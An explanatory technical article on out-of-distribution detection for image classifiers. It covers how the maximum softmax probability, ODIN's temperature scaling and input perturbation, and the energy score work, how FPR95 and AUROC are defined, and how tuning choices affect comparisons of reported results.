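# Out-of-distribution detection by input perturbation, and how to compare it fairly with tuned baselines

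## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is a detector scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Researchers study it mostly on image classifiers, which assign every picture to one class from a fixed list. An ordinary classifier has no option for "none of these", so it assigns a class even to a picture of something that is not on the list, often with a high probability. In medicine or driving, such an error can pass unnoticed. If a detector flags the picture, the system can discard it or hand it to a person.

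One family of detectors, which began with a method called ODIN in 2017, changes each picture slightly before scoring it. The reported gains are large, but it is hard to judge how much of them comes from this change without knowing what a detection score is and how researchers evaluate it.

### From logits to a confidence score

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) gave a CIFAR-10 classifier a photograph of a house number. None of the ten classes fits, yet the classifier gave its top class a probability of 0.99, close to the 1.0 it gave for a real CIFAR-10 picture.

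Such a probability takes two steps to compute. The network first produces one raw number for each class, the logit, and the class with the highest logit is its answer. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced ODIN, write the softmax with an adjustable temperature T:

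pᵢ = exp(fᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ / T)

Here fᵢ is the logit of class i, and the sum in the denominator runs over all classes. T is 1 during training and by default afterward.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a picture the logits 6, 2 and 1. At temperature T = 1, the top class gets a probability of 97.6%. A lead of four units gives near certainty because the exponential function grows fast. Only the differences between the logits matter, so 106, 102 and 101 would give the same probabilities. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. At T = 10 the top class gets 43.9%, and at T = 1000 it gets 33.4%, barely more than an even split.

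Temperature never changes which class is most probable, but it can change which of two pictures gets the more confident answer. A second picture, with logits 6, 4 and −4, gets 88.1% for its top class at T = 1, well below the first picture's 97.6%. At T = 10 it gets 45.7%, above the first picture's 43.9%. At a low temperature, the top probability depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and the next highest, while at a high temperature the gaps to all the other logits matter. A detector ranks pictures, so its results can depend on T.

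The softmax compares the known classes with one another and has no term for how well any of them fits, which helps explain the house number's 0.99. *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. It may confidently mislabel an airplane if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs. The paper concludes that there is no simple fix, because training on the known classes alone can't be expected to teach a classifier to identify outliers.

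### The baseline detector

The simplest detector still uses this flawed number. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed scoring each input by the probability of its top class, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). According to the survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), that paper also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and MSP still took some effort to beat five years later.

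Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged a weakness of MSP. When they gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class got an average probability of 91%, which is useless as an estimate of how likely the classifier is to be right. MSP still has some value for ranking inputs, because real digits tended to score even higher. In 90% of random pairs of one real digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher MSP. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and photographs of scenes as outliers, the CIFAR-10 image had the higher MSP in 95% of pairs.

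A detector needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision. It accepts inputs that score above the threshold as in-distribution (ID), meaning from the same kind of data as the training set, and flags the rest as outliers. Operators usually choose the threshold that accepts 95% of a set of ID images, so the detector wrongly flags the other 5%. Setting the threshold this way requires no outliers.

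MSP, ODIN and the energy score are post-hoc detectors, which means they work on an already trained classifier without retraining. Liu and colleagues compute the energy score from the same logits as MSP, but with a different formula. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), whose benchmark *OpenOOD* runs many detectors under common conditions, note that post-hoc methods are practical because they are easy to add to an existing system and work with many network designs and training procedures.

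### The data

Six collections of images recur in this research.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes | ID |
| CIFAR-100 | The same numbers and size, 100 classes | ID, or outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier |
| SVHN | Photographs of house-number digits | Outliers |
| TinyImageNet | A 200-class subset of ImageNet with 10,000 test images | Outliers |
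| LSUN | Photographs of 10 kinds of scene, with 10,000 test images | Outliers |
| ImageNet | About 1.2 million training photographs, 1,000 classes | ID in large-scale tests |

TinyImageNet and LSUN images are larger than those in CIFAR, so Liang and colleagues made two test sets from each dataset, one by cropping images to 32 × 32 pixels and the other by shrinking whole images to that size.

Researchers use training data to set the network's weights, validation data to choose settings such as the temperature, and test data to measure the finished detector. The measurement is only trustworthy if the test images were not used to train the network or choose settings. For an OOD detector, this applies to the outliers as well as to the ID images. Anyone who chooses a temperature by trying it on outliers needs different outliers for the test. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the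 successor to the first OpenOOD benchmark, also requires that the validation and test outliers have no classes in common.

Far-OOD inputs plainly differ from the training data, so they are much easier to detect than near-OOD inputs, which resemble it. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as near-OOD, since both, like CIFAR-10, consist of pictures of particular objects. They count house numbers, handwritten digits, surface textures and scenes as far-OOD. They first removed 1,203 TinyImageNet pictures that overlap with the CIFAR classes, because a picture of a dog, for example, is not out-of-distribution for a classifier trained to recognize dogs.

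The labels "near" and "far" are only a rough guide to difficulty. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues grouped the outlier sets by how well existing detectors handled them, because with a thousand varied classes it is hard to say what resembles the training data. On the CIFAR benchmarks they grouped the sets by content, and there the far-OOD sets are not always easier to detect. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, MSP ranked the ID image above the outlier in 88.0% of random pairs for near-OOD and 90.7% for far-OOD. With a CIFAR-100 classifier the order reversed, at 80.3% for near-OOD and 77.8% for far-OOD.

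Researchers must also choose what counts as an outlier. Zhang and colleagues define outliers by class, so a blurry photograph of a dog remains in-distribution. In *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of benchmarks for medical images, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) also test whether detectors can pick out altered images of familiar classes. They argue that medical classifiers often have too little training data to cope with such images. One of their classifiers identifies surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and they test whether a detector can tell clear frames from smoky ones that come from the same hospital and show the same instruments. The near-OOD set for this classifier includes gallbladder operations with other instruments, and the far-OOD set includes eye surgery.

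### Two measures of success

Plain accuracy is a poor measure for a detector. If 99 inputs in 100 are in-distribution, a detector that accepts everything is right 99% of the time but never detects an out-of-distribution input. Most papers therefore report two other figures.

FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Some papers report the complement, TNR at 95% TPR, which is the share of outliers rejected at that threshold.

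AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random outlier, so the percentages of random pairs given above for MSP are AUROC values. A detector that guesses gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Lowering the threshold makes the detector accept more ID inputs and more outliers, and the curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of outliers accepted. FPR95 describes a single point on that curve.

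A small example shows how much the two can differ. Detectors A and B both give twenty ID images the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. Detector A gives five outliers the scores 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 12.5, while detector B gives the same outliers 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 18.5.

To compute FPR95, we set the threshold to accept 19 of the 20 ID images, which means accepting any score of 2 or more. Detector A then accepts three of the five outliers, those at 2.5, 3.5 and 12.5, so its FPR95 is 60%. Detector B accepts only the one at 18.5, so its FPR95 is 20%.

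AUROC is the percentage of outlier-ID pairs in which the ID image scores higher. Here there are 5 × 20 = 100 pairs. Under detector A, the five outliers score below 20, 19, 18, 17 and 8 ID images. Under detector B, they score below 20, 20, 20, 20 and 2. Both totals are 82, so both detectors have an AUROC of 82%.

Detector B ranks one outlier above almost everything, which lowers its AUROC considerably. FPR95 depends only on whether the outlier got past the threshold, so it would be the same if the outlier had scored 2.5. A detector can therefore improve on one measure and get worse on the other, and a paper that reports only one would not show this. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with the energy score on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with SVHN as the outliers, FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6% while AUROC fell from 91.9% to 91.0%. With texture photographs as the outliers, FPR95 improved by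 6.5 points and AUROC fell by 3.3.

### Which inputs count as positive

The meaning of "false positive" depends on which inputs count as positive, and researchers differ on this. Liang et al. and Liu et al. count ID inputs as positive, so a false positive is an outlier that the detector accepts, which gives the definition of FPR95 above. Zhang et al. count outliers as positive, so a false positive is an ID input that the detector flags, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers.

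In the example, catching at least 95% of five outliers means catching all five. To do so, detector A has to flag everything up to 12.5, which includes 12 of the 20 ID images, or 60%. Detector B has to flag everything up to 18.5, which includes 18 of the 20, or 90%.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 82% | 82% |
| FPR95, ID inputs positive | 60% | 20% |
| FPR95, outliers positive | 60% | 90% |

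B is far better than A by one definition and far worse by the other. With thousands of outliers instead of five, the numbers would change in smaller steps, but the two definitions would still measure different things. AUROC doesn't have this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores doesn't change it.

Papers have long differed on whether ID inputs or outliers count as positive. Zhang and colleagues cite Hendrycks and Gimpel as a precedent for counting outliers as positive, but Hendrycks and Gimpel introduce their image tests with ID images as positive and treat outliers as positive only for an additional measure. Yang and colleagues counted ID inputs as positive in the first version of OpenOOD, so the convention changed between versions, and FPR95 values from the two papers are not directly comparable. The README for the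 OpenOOD (2022) code does not state which class is positive. Both OpenOOD papers use AUROC as their main measure, which limits the effect of this inconsistency.

Gutbrod and colleagues, who built on OpenOOD, treat outliers as positive but define FPR95 as the false positive rate when 95% of ID data is correctly classified. Read literally, this definition would give every detector an FPR95 of 5%, since the false positives would be exactly the remaining ID data. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) lists papers that treat outliers as positive and papers that treat ID data as positive, and notes that their FPR95 figures are different metrics. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) adds that papers cite one another while switching between the definitions without explanation. Neither convention has become standard,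 and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts ID inputs as positive.

Both definitions are reasonable. An operator who can tolerate losing 5% of good inputs wants to know how many outliers still get through. One who can tolerate missing only 5% of outliers wants to know how many good inputs would be rejected, but needs a representative sample of outliers to set the threshold. The ODIN and energy papers both report how many outliers get through, so FPR95 has that meaning from here on unless stated otherwise.

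## How does ODIN work, and why should changing the input help?

ODIN ("out-of-distribution detector for neural networks") adds a high temperature to MSP and changes the image slightly before computing the final score. Liang and colleagues intended both additions to push the scores of ID images and outliers further apart without changing the classifier's weights.

### The procedure

Besides the threshold, the method has two settings, the temperature T and the perturbation size ε. It handles each image x in five steps.

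1. Run x through the network, divide the logits by T and note the predicted class ŷ.
2. Compute the gradient of log S(x; T), where S is the softmax probability of class ŷ at temperature T. The gradient has one entry for every pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which log S rises as that value increases.
3. Move every pixel value by ε, up where its gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative.
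4. Run the changed image x̃ through the network, divide the new logits by T and take the highest softmax probability as the score.
5. Accept the image as in-distribution if the score is above the threshold, and flag it otherwise.

Step 3 as a formula is

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The procedure needs no true label because it uses the class the network predicts. If the detector accepts an image, the classifier labels the original rather than the changed copy, so ODIN never alters the classifier's answers.

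ODIN's input perturbation comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. A standard method for making them changes every pixel value by the same small amount, in the direction that lowers the probability of the true class. ODIN moves the pixels the other way, to raise the probability of the predicted class. It uses the gradient only to change the image, and still takes its score from the network's output. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) distinguishes ODIN on this basis from its own detector, GradNorm, which takes its score from the gradients.

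The change is far too small to see. Liang and colleagues measure its size, ε, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a typical setting is 0.0014. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Local Is Local Enough?* that this is 0.357 grey levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so saving the changed image would round every value back to the original.

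How far a given ε moves the pixels depends on the scale on which it is applied. Networks usually receive standardized pixel values, which are computed by subtracting the dataset's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. The code that Liang and colleagues released, *ODIN*, divides the step by the same standard deviation, so ε is still measured on the original 0-to-1 scale. Without that correction, the same ε would move the pixels only a quarter as far.

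The pytorch-ood library departs further from the original. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.odin* sets ε to 0.05 by default, which, even on standardized inputs, moves each pixel about nine times as far as 0.0014 does in the original code. The default loss function also takes the gradient of the top logit alone instead of the log probability. The code applies the temperature only when it computes the gradient, so the final score uses T = 1. Results from this version with its defaults therefore describe a different detector from the original ODIN.

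All versions need more computation than MSP, which runs the image through the network once (one forward pass). ODIN needs two forward passes and a backward pass to compute the gradient. *Towards Robust Deep Learning using Entropic Losses* (2022) estimates that this makes each decision at least three times slower and at least triples the energy use. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports timings for a CIFAR-10 classifier that handles one image at a time. MSP took 11.6 milliseconds per image on a graphics card and 18.1 on an ordinary processor. Perturbing the input took 39.2 and 242.4 milliseconds, respectively, excluding the final scoring pass.

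### What a high temperature does to the ranking

Liang and colleagues explain the two additions separately, starting with the temperature. Write Δᵢ = f_ŷ − fᵢ for the gap between the top logit and the logit of class i. Dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(f_ŷ / T) gives

S = 1 / Σᵢ exp(−Δᵢ / T)

If T is much larger than the gaps, each exponential is close to 1 − Δᵢ/T + Δᵢ²/(2T²). With N classes, the sum is then approximately

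N − (N − 1) · U₁ / T + (N − 1) · U₂ / (2T²)

where U₁ is the average gap between the top logit and the N − 1 others, and U₂ is the average of the squared gaps. At a very high temperature the last term is negligible, and taking logarithms leaves

log S ≈ −log N + ((N − 1) / N) · U₁ / T

N and T are the same for every image, so the score ranks images by U₁ alone.

The two three-class pictures from the previous section, which swapped ranks when T rose from 1 to 10, show the effect. The picture with logits 6, 2 and 1 has U₁ = (4 + 5) / 2 = 4.5, and the one with logits 6, 4 and −4 has U₁ = (2 + 10) / 2 = 6, so the second ranks higher at a high temperature.

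Whether the new ranking is better depends on the logits of real images. Liang and colleagues studied a DenseNet, a common type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. They found that ID images tend to have a larger U₁ than outliers and that, among images with a similar U₁, ID images tend to have a larger U₂, which means their gaps are more uneven. In their example, a photograph of a dog had a logit for "dog" that was close to the one for "cat" but far above those for "car" and "truck", because dogs look more like cats than vehicles. A cropped TinyImageNet picture also had one high logit, but the others were all close together.

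At T = 1, uneven gaps between the logits lower the dog image's score. Its cat logit is close enough to the dog logit to take a good part of the probability, while the TinyImageNet image has no other logit close to its largest. The U₂ term in the formula represents this effect, and it lowers the score more for ID images. A high temperature removes the penalty because the U₂ term shrinks as 1/T², while the U₁ term shrinks only as 1/T.

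The same reasoning implies that raising T further can't change the ranking once the U₂ term is negligible. Liang and colleagues saw little change in their results above T = 100 and proved that, without perturbation, the detection error approaches a constant as T grows.

At such temperatures the score serves only to rank images and is no longer a usable probability. With ten classes, every image scores just above 10%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* contrasts this with calibration, where engineers choose a much lower temperature so that a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right.

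### Why the perturbation could separate the two groups

The second half of the explanation concerns the change to the image. When the pixel values change by a tiny amount, log S changes by approximately the sum of each gradient entry times the change in its pixel value. ODIN moves each value by ε in the direction of its gradient entry's sign, so every product is positive and equals ε times the entry's absolute value. Adding them up gives

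log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁, the 1-norm, is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries.

The perturbation therefore raises the scores of both outliers and ID images. If it raised all log scores equally, their ranking would stay the same and detection would not improve. It can help only if it raises the log scores of ID images more, which under this approximation means that ID images have larger gradient norms.

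Liang and colleagues measured those norms on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet. CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger norms than images from most of the outlier sets. ID images also had larger norms, on average, than outliers with the same softmax score. This second finding matters more because it means the gradient carries information that the score lacks. If gradient norms only rose and fell with the score, the perturbation would change the spacing between scores but not the ranking of the images.

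In an invented example, a classifier with 10 classes runs at T = 1000. An outlier has U₁ = 10 and an ID image has U₁ = 9.5, so the temperature-scaled score wrongly ranks the outlier above the ID image. The outlier's log score is 0.9 × 10 / 1000 = 0.00900 above −log 10, and the ID image's is 0.9 × 9.5 / 1000 = 0.00855 above it, a difference of only 0.00045. The perturbation uses ε = 0.0012, and the outlier's gradient norm is 0.2. The table shows the result for two possible gradient norms of the ID image.

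| | Outlier | ID image, norm 0.5 | ID image, norm 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score above −log 10, before | 0.00900 | 0.00855 | 0.00855 |
| Increase from the perturbation | 0.00024 | 0.00060 | 0.00084 |
| Log score above −log 10, after | 0.00924 | 0.00915 | 0.00939 |

With a norm of 0.5, the outlier's score is still higher than the ID image's, but the difference shrinks from 0.00045 to 0.00009. With a norm of 0.7, the ID image scores higher. Differences this small matter because a high temperature compresses all the scores into a narrow range, so a tiny increase can raise one image's score above many others.

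The temperature itself drops out of the comparison. At high T, log S is a constant plus 1/T times the difference between the top logit and the mean of all the logits. Call that difference m, which equals (N − 1)/N times U₁. The gradient of log S is then 1/T times the gradient of m, so the score and the increase shrink together as T grows. To first order, ODIN ranks images by

m + ε · ‖∇ₓ m‖₁

At a high temperature, then, ε is the only setting that still affects the ranking. It sets the weight of the gradient norm relative to the logits. This weight is zero at ε = 0 and increases with ε.

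### How far the argument holds

ID images have been observed to have larger gradients in particular networks and datasets, but this does not follow from the formula. Liang and colleagues qualify the observation with "most" when they compare the outlier sets. The perturbation would not help detect outliers whose gradients are as large as those of ID images, and it would make detection worse if the outliers' gradients were larger.

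The argument also assumes that log S is a linear function of the pixel values over the whole step. The network is not linear, so the slope changes as the pixels move away from the original image, where the gradient was computed. The resulting error grows roughly with the square of ε, while the predicted increase grows only in proportion to ε, so the prediction becomes useless when ε is large enough. The network may even assign the changed image to a different class, and then the score in step 4 belongs to a class whose gradient ODIN never computed. Liang and colleagues found that detection gets worse when ε is very large, and they suggest that the likely reason is the higher-order terms that the linear approximation leaves out.

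For years there was little evidence on whether the usual ε is small enough for the linear approximation to hold. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on four ImageNet classifiers: two versions of ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 1,000 outliers from OpenImage-O, with T = 1000 and ε = 0.0014. For each image, they measured how far it could move in ODIN's direction before the network's internal representation differed from the linear prediction by more than 10%.

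The median distance was between 0.015 and 0.13 grey levels, depending on the network and the image set. ODIN's step of 0.357 grey levels exceeded this limit for every image on the two ResNets and for at least 93% of images on the other two networks. The score still moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of the predicted size. Szymkowiak and colleagues traced the shortfall to the network rather than the softmax, which is very nearly linear in the logits at T = 1000.

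So ODIN's step does raise the score, but the gradient norm predicts the size of the increase poorly. This weakens the explanation, which depends on those sizes. In the example above, suppose both images gained only half of what the formula predicts. The ID image with norm 0.7 would gain 0.00042 and the outlier 0.00012. The difference of 0.00030 would be smaller than the original gap of 0.00045, so the outlier would still score higher. If the shortfall were greater for one group than for the other, the perturbation could help more or less than the formula suggests. The test used ImageNet classifiers, which take much larger images than the CIFAR networks in the original experiments, so it doesn't show how accurate the approximation was for those networks. It does show that a detector can work with this ε even when the first-order approximation is inaccurate.

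### The reported results

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on three networks trained on CIFAR-10: a 100-layer DenseNet and two Wide ResNets. WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and is ten times the standard width, while WRN-40-4 has 40 layers and is four times the standard width. Hendrycks and Gimpel had used the WRN-40-4 design for the original MSP baseline. All three networks classify well, with CIFAR-10 test error rates of 4.8% for the DenseNet, 3.7% for WRN-28-10 and 4.3% for WRN-40-4.

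There were seven sets of outliers. Four came from TinyImageNet and LSUN, each in a cropped and a resized version. The fifth was iSUN, 8,925 photographs of scenes shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The last two contained random noise. In one, every colour value came from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and in the other from a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and variance 1, clipped to the same range.

The table gives FPR95 in percent for each CIFAR-10 network, first with MSP and then with ODIN.

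| Outliers | DenseNet | WRN-28-10 | WRN-40-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7 → 4.3 | 38.9 → 23.4 | 49.8 → 36.7 |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 40.8 → 7.5 | 45.6 → 25.5 | 62.3 → 49.1 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 → 8.7 | 35.0 → 21.8 | 34.6 → 23.0 |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6 → 3.8 | 35.0 → 17.6 | 54.5 → 35.1 |
| iSUN | 37.2 → 6.3 | 40.6 → 21.3 | 58.6 → 41.0 |
| Uniform noise | 23.5 → 0.0 | 1.6 → 0.0 | 26.6 → 3.2 |
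| Gaussian noise | 12.3 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 21.8 → 0.9 |

ODIN improved FPR95 in every case. The best-known result, from Liang and colleagues' abstract, is for the DenseNet on cropped TinyImageNet, where the share of outliers accepted as in-distribution fell from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3% with ODIN.

On the same outliers, ODIN gained 30.4 points with the DenseNet, but only 15.5 with WRN-28-10 and 13.1 with WRN-40-4. The choice of network mattered about as much as the choice of detector, since WRN-40-4 with ODIN still let through slightly more of these outliers than the DenseNet did with plain MSP. Accuracy doesn't explain the differences in gain, because WRN-28-10 is the best classifier of the three but gained only about half as much as the DenseNet.

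The improvement also looks smaller in AUROC. On cropped TinyImageNet, AUROC rose from 95.3% to 99.1% for the DenseNet, from 92.9% to 94.2% for WRN-28-10, and from 87.3% to 89.3% for WRN-40-4. On resized TinyImageNet, WRN-28-10's FPR95 improved by 20.1 points but its AUROC by only 1.1. Most of that change was near the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, and the overall ranking improved little.

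With CIFAR-100 as the training data, MSP does much worse, so ODIN has more room to improve on it. For the DenseNet, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 67.8% to 17.3% on cropped TinyImageNet, from 82.2% to 44.3% on the resized version, and from 88.3% to 0.5% on uniform noise. It gained far less when the ID images and the outliers both came from CIFAR-100 but belonged to different classes.

### How Liang and colleagues chose T and ε

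Liang and colleagues chose the settings behind these figures separately for each network and each outlier set. They held out 1,000 random images from each outlier set and tried ten temperatures (1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1000) with 21 evenly spaced values of ε from 0 to 0.004. They kept whichever of these 210 combinations had the lowest FPR95 on the held-out images, then measured the detector on the rest. *Generalized ODIN* (2020), which modifies the method to choose ε without outliers, describes the original validation set as half ID images and half outliers. It also says that the original procedure produces a separate ε for each outlier set in the benchmark.

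One of the 210 combinations, T = 1 with ε = 0, is MSP itself, so the search could never select a detector with a higher FPR95 than the baseline on the held-out images. Choosing by FPR95 may also partly explain why the gains look so much larger in FPR95 than in AUROC.

For the five photographic outlier sets, the search gave T = 1000 on all three networks, whether they were trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The best ε varied much more. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, it was 0.0014 on six of the seven outlier sets. For WRN-28-10, it ranged from 0.0005 to 0.0014 on the same six, and for networks trained on CIFAR-100 it went as high as 0.0038. For cropped LSUN, the search gave ε = 0 on all three CIFAR-10 networks, so the whole gain there came from the temperature. It also gave ε = 0 for a handwritten-digit classifier.

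The published details of the search are not entirely consistent. Some ε values, such as 0.0005 and 0.0011, fall between the points of the stated grid, which are 0.0002 apart. For WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-100, the instructions released with the code recommend an ε of 0.0048 against cropped LSUN, which is above the stated maximum of 0.004, while the paper gives 0.0038. The instructions also set T = 1000 in all cases, whereas the paper lists T = 1 for some of the noise sets. None of this changes the method, but a reader who follows the description exactly will not arrive at all the published settings.

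ODIN's released code leaves the first 1,000 images of each set out of the test. The held-out outliers still come from the same collection as the test outliers, so the detector is in effect tuned on the kind of outliers it will be tested on. The OpenOOD v1.5 rule against shared classes would not allow this.

Liang and colleagues tested how sensitive the search is to its data. They varied the number of held-out images from 200 to 2,000, and FPR95 stabilized with more than 1,000 images. They also tuned the detector on one outlier set and tested it on the others, and concluded that the choice of tuning set appears not to matter.

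Many later users skip the search and fix T = 1000 and ε = 0.0014. These are the default settings in OpenOOD v1.5, according to Szymkowiak and colleagues. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) uses them too, on the grounds that tuning ε would require labelled outliers, which its protocol forbids. But 0.0014 was the best choice for one DenseNet on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values each. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528, and the 1-norm in ODIN's formula sums the absolute values of the gradient over all of them, so we have no particular reason to expect the same ε to suit both.

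## How does the energy score work, and how does perturbation act on it?

ODIN keeps the softmax but changes its temperature and perturbs the image. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces the softmax score and uses the unmodified image. Like MSP, it needs only one forward pass, but it uses information that the softmax discards.

### From MSP to the energy score

The softmax ignores how high the logits are overall, while the energy score takes this into account:

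energy score = T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ / T)

With T = 1, an image with logits 6, 2 and 1 gets an energy score of 6.02. Adding 100 to every logit raises the score to 106.02 but leaves the softmax unchanged.

The name comes from physics, where the negative of this quantity is called "free energy". In the literature, familiar images therefore have low energy. Liu and colleagues reverse the sign when they set a threshold, so a higher score means the image is more likely to be in-distribution.

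The link to MSP follows from the definition of the softmax. At T = 1, MSP is exp(f_max) divided by Σᵢ exp(fᵢ), where f_max is the top logit. Taking logarithms gives

log MSP = f_max − energy score

Liu and colleagues observe that both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID images than for outliers, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of that difference.

| Logits | Top logit | Energy score | MSP |
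|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 4 | 10 | 10.005 | 0.995 |
| 7, 1, 1 | 7 | 7.005 | 0.995 |

The first picture's top logit and energy score are both three units higher than the second's, but the two pictures have the same MSP. Similarly, the house number that a CIFAR-10 classifier labelled with a probability of 0.99 had an energy score of 7.11, while the real CIFAR-10 picture beside it scored 11.19.

The same equation, rearranged, shows what the energy score mostly consists of:

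energy score = f_max − log MSP

For a confident prediction, −log MSP is close to zero, so the energy score is almost the same as the top logit. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) tested both on CIFAR-100 classifiers from the OpenOOD benchmark. The top logit had an AUROC of 81.1% on near-OOD data and 79.7% on far-OOD data, and the energy score had 80.9% and 79.8%.

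The extra term raises the score when the classifier spreads its probability over several classes. An image with logits 7, 7 and 7 gets an energy score of 8.10, higher than the 7.005 for an image with logits 7, 1 and 1, although the classifier gives all three classes equal probability in the first image. The term can add at most log N for N classes, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. The energy score therefore measures how high the logits are, and an outlier with several high logits can get a high score.

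### Does the energy score track density?

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer the energy score, which they describe as "provably aligned" with the probability density of the inputs. This density is high for the kinds of image that are common in the data and low for rare ones, so a detector that had access to it could flag images with low density.

Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set out the derivation. It treats exp(f_y(x)) as an unnormalized probability of seeing image x together with class y. Adding up the classes and dividing by a constant Z, the total over all possible images and classes, gives a density p(x). At T = 1,

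log p(x) = energy score − log Z

Z is the same for every image, so ranking images by energy score gives the same order as ranking them by p(x) and doesn't require computing Z.

The algebra is correct, but the density p(x) that the logits define need not be the density of the training data. Ordinary training minimizes the negative log of the softmax probability of the correct class. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits raises its energy score by that number but leaves this loss unchanged, and the number could be different for each image. Two classifiers could therefore have identical class probabilities for every image, and the same loss, but rank the images differently by energy score.

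Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless pushes up the energy scores of training images. A training step raises the correct logit in proportion to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class, and lowers each other logit in proportion to its own probability. If the step could adjust one image's logits directly, it would raise that image's energy score whenever p_y is between one half and one. This is a reason to expect high scores for ID images, but not to expect low scores for outliers, because the loss includes no outliers and changes to the network's weights may raise their logits too.

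Even an accurate density might not make a good detector. Both Liu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues warn that densities from deep generative models, which are trained to model the data itself, are unreliable for this task. These models can assign a high likelihood to outliers.

Liu and colleagues' own comparison with JEM, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to model the density of images as well as their classes, illustrates the problem. Using JEM's likelihood as the score gave an AUROC of 67% with either SVHN or CIFAR-100 as the outliers. JEM's softmax score reached 89% on SVHN and 87% on CIFAR-100, and the energy score of an ordinary classifier reached 91% and 87%. If tracking density were the main reason for the energy score's success, JEM's likelihood should have done well too. The detection results therefore support the energy score more than the density argument does.

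### The original results

Liu and colleagues tested the score on WideResNets with six outlier sets: Textures (photographs of surface patterns), Places365 (scenes), SVHN, iSUN and two versions of LSUN. The table gives the results for the CIFAR-10 network in percent, in the order MSP, energy score, ODIN.

| Outliers | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28 / 52.79 / 49.12 | 88.50 / 85.22 / 84.97 |
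| SVHN | 48.49 / 35.59 / 33.55 | 91.89 / 90.96 / 91.96 |
| Places365 | 59.48 / 40.14 / 57.40 | 88.20 / 89.89 / 84.49 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80 / 8.26 / 15.52 | 95.65 / 98.35 / 97.04 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15 / 27.58 / 26.62 | 91.37 / 94.24 / 94.57 |
| iSUN | 56.03 / 33.68 / 32.05 | 89.83 / 92.62 / 93.50 |
| Mean | 51.04 / 33.01 / 35.71 | 90.90 / 91.88 / 91.09 |

Compared with MSP, the energy score improved mean FPR95 by 18.0 points but mean AUROC by only 1.0. On two sets, Textures and SVHN, FPR95 improved but AUROC fell.

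The energy score's mean FPR95 is 2.7 points lower than ODIN's because ODIN did far worse on one of the six outlier sets, Places365. ODIN had the lower FPR95 on four of the other sets, by 1.0 to 3.7 points. Without Places365, the means would be 31.6% for the energy score and 31.4% for ODIN.

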